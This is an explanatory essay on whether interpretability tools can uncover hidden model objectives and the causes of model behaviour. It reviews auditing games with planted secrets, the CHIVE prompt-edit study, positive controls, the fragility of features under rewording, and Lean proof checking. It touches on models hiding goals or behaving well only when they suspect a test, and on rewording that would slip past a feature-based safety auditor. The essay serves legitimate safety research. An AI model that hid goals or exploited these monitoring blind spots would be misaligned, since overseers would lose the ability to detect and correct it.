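In an "auditing game", researchers train a model to have a peculiarity and hide it. An auditor, often another AI model, then tries to discover the peculiarity, with or without an interpretability tool. The tool's "uplift" is how much it improves the auditor's performance. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that several tools that read activations have given clear uplift in these games.

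In one game, the goal is to guess a model's secret word. A good strategy is to read the activation at the marker that opens the model's turn and look for concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. If the user has only asked about the weather and the reading includes a violin, "violin" is a good guess. Similar strategies have worked on models that researchers had given a hidden objective.

The auditors could have failed, so their success is evidence that the tools can detect something. But the researchers had planted each secret by briefly training the model on a narrow subject, and a tool's performance can depend heavily on the details of that training. A model's ordinary habits come from its training as a whole, and nobody has a list of them.

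### Mistakes that nobody planted

To test tools on ordinary behaviour, Karvonen's team needed another source of ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the tool. They got it by editing prompts. If a phrase in the prompt causes a mistake, the mistake should become rarer when someone changes the phrase. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), automates this kind of experiment:

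1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30 percent of the time. It writes a yes-or-no question for recognising each one.
3. Claude then tests possible causes, usually with 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. The model under study answers each edited prompt 30 times, and a different Claude model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
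4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the researchers discard the weaker investigations.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first input, rounds down and adds the second input. For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

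The names "max" and "min", which suggest the ends of a range, probably caused the mistake. When Claude renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the mistake fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

Karvonen's team expected many of Claude's explanations to be partly wrong, so they used as ground truth only whether an edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred. They took up to four claims from each investigation, each stating that a particular edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out anything in between. The edit to Gemma's prompt changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about it counted as true.

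The wide gap between the thresholds guards against chance differences, since two sets of 30 answers to the same prompt can easily differ by 10 points. The false claims were plausible, because each came from a hypothesis that Claude had thought worth testing. The researchers also removed claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the effect did not recur. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They repeated the tests without these filters and reached the same conclusions.

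### No better than reading the transcript

The researchers then gave another AI model, the predictor, a conversation and a claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. In some runs the predictor could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a model that answers questions in English about another model's activations.
- A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in English, as in Anthropic's experiments with Claude.
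- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a short list of active features, each with a label such as "famous streamers".

The table gives the AUC for the claims about Gemma. The AUC is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
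|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools didn't help with the claims about Qwen3-8B either. Testing predictors from other companies mattered because Claude models had found the behaviours and written the claims, so another Claude might have had an unfair advantage in judging them from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues also varied how often the predictor could consult a tool, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better instructions and settings, but the tools still didn't help.

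The predictors did take the tools' output into account, and sometimes they were right to. In one case, Gemma had recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma distinguished programs that can write text from those that can't, so the predictor correctly concluded that the addition would make no difference.

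In another conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc because he is one. Gemma had actually copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and it stopped looking up xqc when Claude changed the default. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had identified that setting as the only place where the name appeared.

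The autoencoder usually made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit wouldn't matter. The predictor's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 percent on true ones.

Karvonen's team examined the autoencoder's descriptions to find out why. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never the connection between them. Those the predictor had consulted stated the connection outright for only three of 479 true claims. They hinted at it for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, so they did contain some information. But adding these hints to the transcript-only predictions improved the AUC by only 0.001, which suggests that the predictor could already get most of that information from the conversation.

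### Why the secrets were easier to find

Karvonen's team explain the difference between their result and the auditing games by noting that a planted secret shows up in the activations as something that doesn't belong in the conversation, while the causes of ordinary behaviour are usually in the conversation already. Gemma was bound to represent "max" and "min" while it read a script that contained them, so finding them in its activations doesn't show that they caused its mistake.

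This seems right, so the two results don't conflict. The tools can help people notice an unexpected concept without helping them work out why a model did something.

The researchers acknowledge limits to the experiment. They let the predictors read activations but not change them, because changing either the prompt or the activations would amount to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. They don't know how high a perfect reader could score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. All three tools read activations, and a method that traces the model's weights might do better. It's also possible that the connection is present in the activations and that better tools may find it. CHIVE also covers only behaviours with a cause that a simple edit can isolate.

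People who build these tools often recommend them as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. Karvonen's team examined this defence too, using four cases in which Anthropic's autoencoder had suggested a cause, including the answers in the wrong language, the rigged calculator and the rhyme about the rabbit. The researchers described each behaviour to two Claude models older than Anthropic's paper and asked for five guesses at its cause. In every case, Anthropic's explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts.

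The researchers already knew the explanations when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. Even so, the autoencoder seems less necessary for coming up with explanations than Anthropic's examples suggest. Someone with three plausible guesses still has to find out which is right, and in CHIVE the tools did not help with that.

Researchers can also train models on the results of these experiments. When Karvonen's team trained Qwen3-8B on tens of thousands of claims about its own behaviour, it became much better at predicting how an edit would change its answers. But Llama-3.1-8B did just as well at predicting Qwen's answers after training on the same claims, and the result held when the team swapped the two models. So Qwen had apparently learned about itself as an outsider would, from a record of its behaviour. That is good enough for many purposes, but it gives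 no reason to think that a model can report hidden states that its behaviour doesn't reveal.

### When finding nothing means nothing

A positive control is a case in which a working instrument is sure to find something. Someone searching a garden for a lost ring with a metal detector, for example, should first bury a coin and pass the detector over it. If the detector misses the coin, its failure to find the ring is no evidence that the ring isn't there. The resting scans in "Cluster failure" were negative controls, because they were supposed to contain nothing to find.

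*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026) described an instrument that failed to detect something known to be present. The research examined how models decide to refuse a request, and whether that decision draws on the way they represent moral content. Researchers often represent a concept as a direction in the space of a model's possible activations. Reblitz-Richardson had three directions for moral content, and measured how much of another direction's length lay in the space they spanned. A score of 1 would mean that the other direction lay entirely within that space, and 0 that it was at right angles to it.

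The positive controls were directions already known to be moral, each held out in turn and measured in the same way. In one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47 at the token where refusal is determined, below the 0.557 that only 5 percent of random directions exceeded. The measurement therefore couldn't distinguish moral directions from random ones at this token, so a low score for the refusal direction would not have shown that refusal had nothing to do with morality.

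The cause was a shortage of room. In a space with n dimensions, a random direction typically has about √(3/n) of its length in any given three-dimensional part. With 4,000 dimensions, that is only 0.03, so a score of 0.4 would be remarkable. But the activations at this token varied in far fewer dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson estimated the number with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

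where each λ is the variance along one of the independent directions in which the activations vary. If they vary equally in ten directions and not at all in any others, the ratio is 10. Here it was 14.7, and √(3/14.7) is 0.45, about the same as the scores of the known moral directions.

Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the measurement as invalid at that position. It doesn't show whether moral content is present, so anyone who wants to know has to measure somewhere else or in another way.

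Errors in other tools went unnoticed because the checks on them were too weak. One method divides a model's internal signal among the components that produced it, so the parts should add up to the whole. In OLMo they added up to 3.05 times the whole, but the original check passed this result because it only required the parts to total at least 90 percent of the whole. The method had skipped a step in which OLMo rescales its signals, and including that step brought the sum to 0.9999 times the whole. The check now also rejects totals above 110 percent.

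A small sample can also make an effect look absent. In an experiment on another model, GPT-OSS-20B, inserting reasoning that excused a harmful request changed none of seven refusals. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the true rate of changed refusals could still be as high as about 43 percent. In a later experiment, strong excuses overturned 6 of 10 refusals.

These examples come from a single research programme with four models, and each failure occurred in only one or two of the models, so they don't show how common such failures are. The case for positive controls doesn't depend on how common they are, and it applies to CHIVE too. The auditing games are the closest CHIVE has to a positive control. They show that such tools can help an auditor with some questions, but they don't show that the tools could have helped with the questions in CHIVE.

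### Features that change with a synonym

A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce a model's activations using features that people can label, and researchers then treat those features as the model's own. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such stand-ins interpretable replacement networks. Another kind, the transcoder, imitates one step of the model's computation. Researchers can use the labels to understand the model only if the labels are faithful, meaning that they agree with what the model does internally.

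In one of Ladner and Althoff's examples, slightly rewording a sentence about growing a culture changed the strongest features from ones about pathogens to ones about workplace culture. A safety auditor reading those features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

They tested this kind of fragility on five families of open models. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after a change of wording. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If 10 of the 20 stay the same, the index is 10/30, or 0.33. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, the index in the worst-affected layer ranged from 0.27 to 0.70, depending on the network. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the index fell as low as 0.05, meaning about 2 of the 20 features stayed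 the same.

Experiments like these can find bad cases but can't rule out worse ones. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used formal verification, which proves a limit that holds for every input in a set. For each sentence, they constructed a continuous region of activations that contained those produced by the reworded versions. They then calculated a number δ and proved that no entry in the stand-in's output differs from the model's by more than δ anywhere in that region. The largest difference found by deliberate search is a lower limit on the true maximum, and δ is an upper limit. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, both limits rose in the later layers, so the rise in δ was not just the result of a cautious proof.

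Training the stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90 percent in one layer of GPT-2, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive a rewording. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason. It changed its next-word prediction for 21 percent of the single-synonym changes, and a faithful stand-in should change when the model does.

Stability alone would be a poor test. As Ladner and Althoff note, a stand-in that always showed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable, whatever the model was doing. Such a stand-in would be useless to a safety auditor, so the proof has to cover faithfulness as well. Their proofs so far cover one layer at a time, because the method can't yet follow a set of inputs through a whole language model.

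### Questions without an answer key

Šekrst and Geld object that nobody can check natural language autoencoders where people most need them. This objection applies to other interpretability tools too. Karvonen and colleagues give examples from Anthropic's published assessments of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic used interpretability tools to investigate whether a model had silently recognised a test, was thinking about how it would be graded, or had unexpressed negative emotions, but hedged most of the results.

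Karvonen's team admit that success on CHIVE would be useless in itself, because anyone who can edit a prompt can run the experiment instead. They defend it as practice for more important questions, which its own questions resemble, so a tool that did well would deserve somewhat more trust elsewhere. A tool that does badly on questions with clear answers is unlikely to do better when the answers are unclear.

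How good the practice is depends on the question. A model may suspect that it is being tested without revealing this anywhere in the conversation, so looking for the suspicion is like looking for the secret word. The auditing games are the closer comparison for this question, and their results are encouraging. Asking whether the suspicion made the model behave well is a question about causes, like those in CHIVE, where the result is discouraging. A researcher who finds signs of suspicion in the activations may therefore have good evidence that the model was suspicious but very little evidence of how the suspicion affected its behavior.

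Doubts about whether a test result carries over to a new model matter more when the tool finds nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool detects 90 percent of planted goals and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of models that have no hidden goal. A researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new model has a hidden goal. If the test results carry over, an alarm raises that probability to about 95 percent, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 10 percent.

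Now suppose there is an even chance that the tool can't detect goals that nobody planted, in which case it would give an alarm for a model with such a goal only 5 percent of the time. An alarm still raises the probability to 90 percent, but the absence of one lowers it only to 36 percent. An alarm is therefore nearly as informative as before, provided that the false-alarm rate carries over. The absence of an alarm is much less reassuring, and people usually want reassurance from a safety test.

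### Checking the proof instead of the model

Sometimes people can check what a model has produced without needing to interpret the model itself. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains it with a square of four numbers, a and b above c and d. The determinant is ad − bc, and the permanent is ad + bc. Fast methods exist for calculating the determinant of a much larger square. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications is comparably fast for the permanent, because the number of steps must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the square.

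Both companies also published their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers. Nobody had to ask the model whether it was sure or look for signs of deception in its activations, because the checkers would have rejected a false step whether it was a mistake or deliberate.

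The check still takes some things on trust, and The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists them. For AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, it recommends treating the author as a possible cheat. Someone trustworthy writes down the statement to be proved, a computer builds the submitted proof in isolation, and several checkers examine it. Even then, the result depends on these assumptions:

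- Lean's logic is sound.
- No single bug affects all of the checkers.
- The software that isolates the proof and passes it to the checkers works properly.
- The formal statement means what people think it means.

Independently written checkers can catch each other's errors, but they can't show that the formal statement matches the intended claim, because they all start from that same statement. NDTV reports that Anthropic gives a similar warning with its proof, saying that Lean doesn't establish whether the formal statements capture everything in the written paper. People have to judge that by reading the statement and its definitions, which is usually far easier than checking a long proof but still takes human reasoning.

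The gap is wider when a theorem is about something outside mathematics. Mason and Anand used Lean to check theorems about whether people can tell, from a language model's text alone, when it has made something up. They point out that Lean confirms only that the conclusions follow from their definitions, and that the substantive question is whether the definitions fit real systems.

A proof checker also needs an exact statement of what would count as success. Mathematicians can write one for the permanent of a matrix, but nobody has one for a model behaving well only because it suspects a test. Anyone who wants to know whether a model is doing this still has to study its behaviour and activations.
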